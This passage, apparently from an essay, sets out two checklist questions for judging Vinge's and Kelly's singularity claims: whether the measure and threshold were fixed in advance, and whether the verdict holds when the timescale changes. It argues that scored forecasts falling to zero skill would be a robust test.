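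3. Did its author fix the measure and the level in advance? Vinge fixed the years and kept to them, but he chose no measure of intelligence or of unpredictability. Kelly fixed nothing. Scored forecasts would provide a measure of unpredictability, and the level of zero skill comes from the formula. The organizers would still have to choose the questions beforehand, and a different choice could give a different answer.

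4. Does the verdict survive a change of scale? Kelly's transitions don't, as he describes them. Writing appears in an instant on a timeline of 300,000 years and takes centuries on a timeline marked in single years, so "continuous from inside, sudden in retrospect" may describe only the timeline. A complete loss of forecasting skill is safer. If corrected forecasts contain no more information than the past average, their skill is zero under any reasonable scoring rule. A partial loss is less secure, because one rule might show a large fall where another showed a small one.
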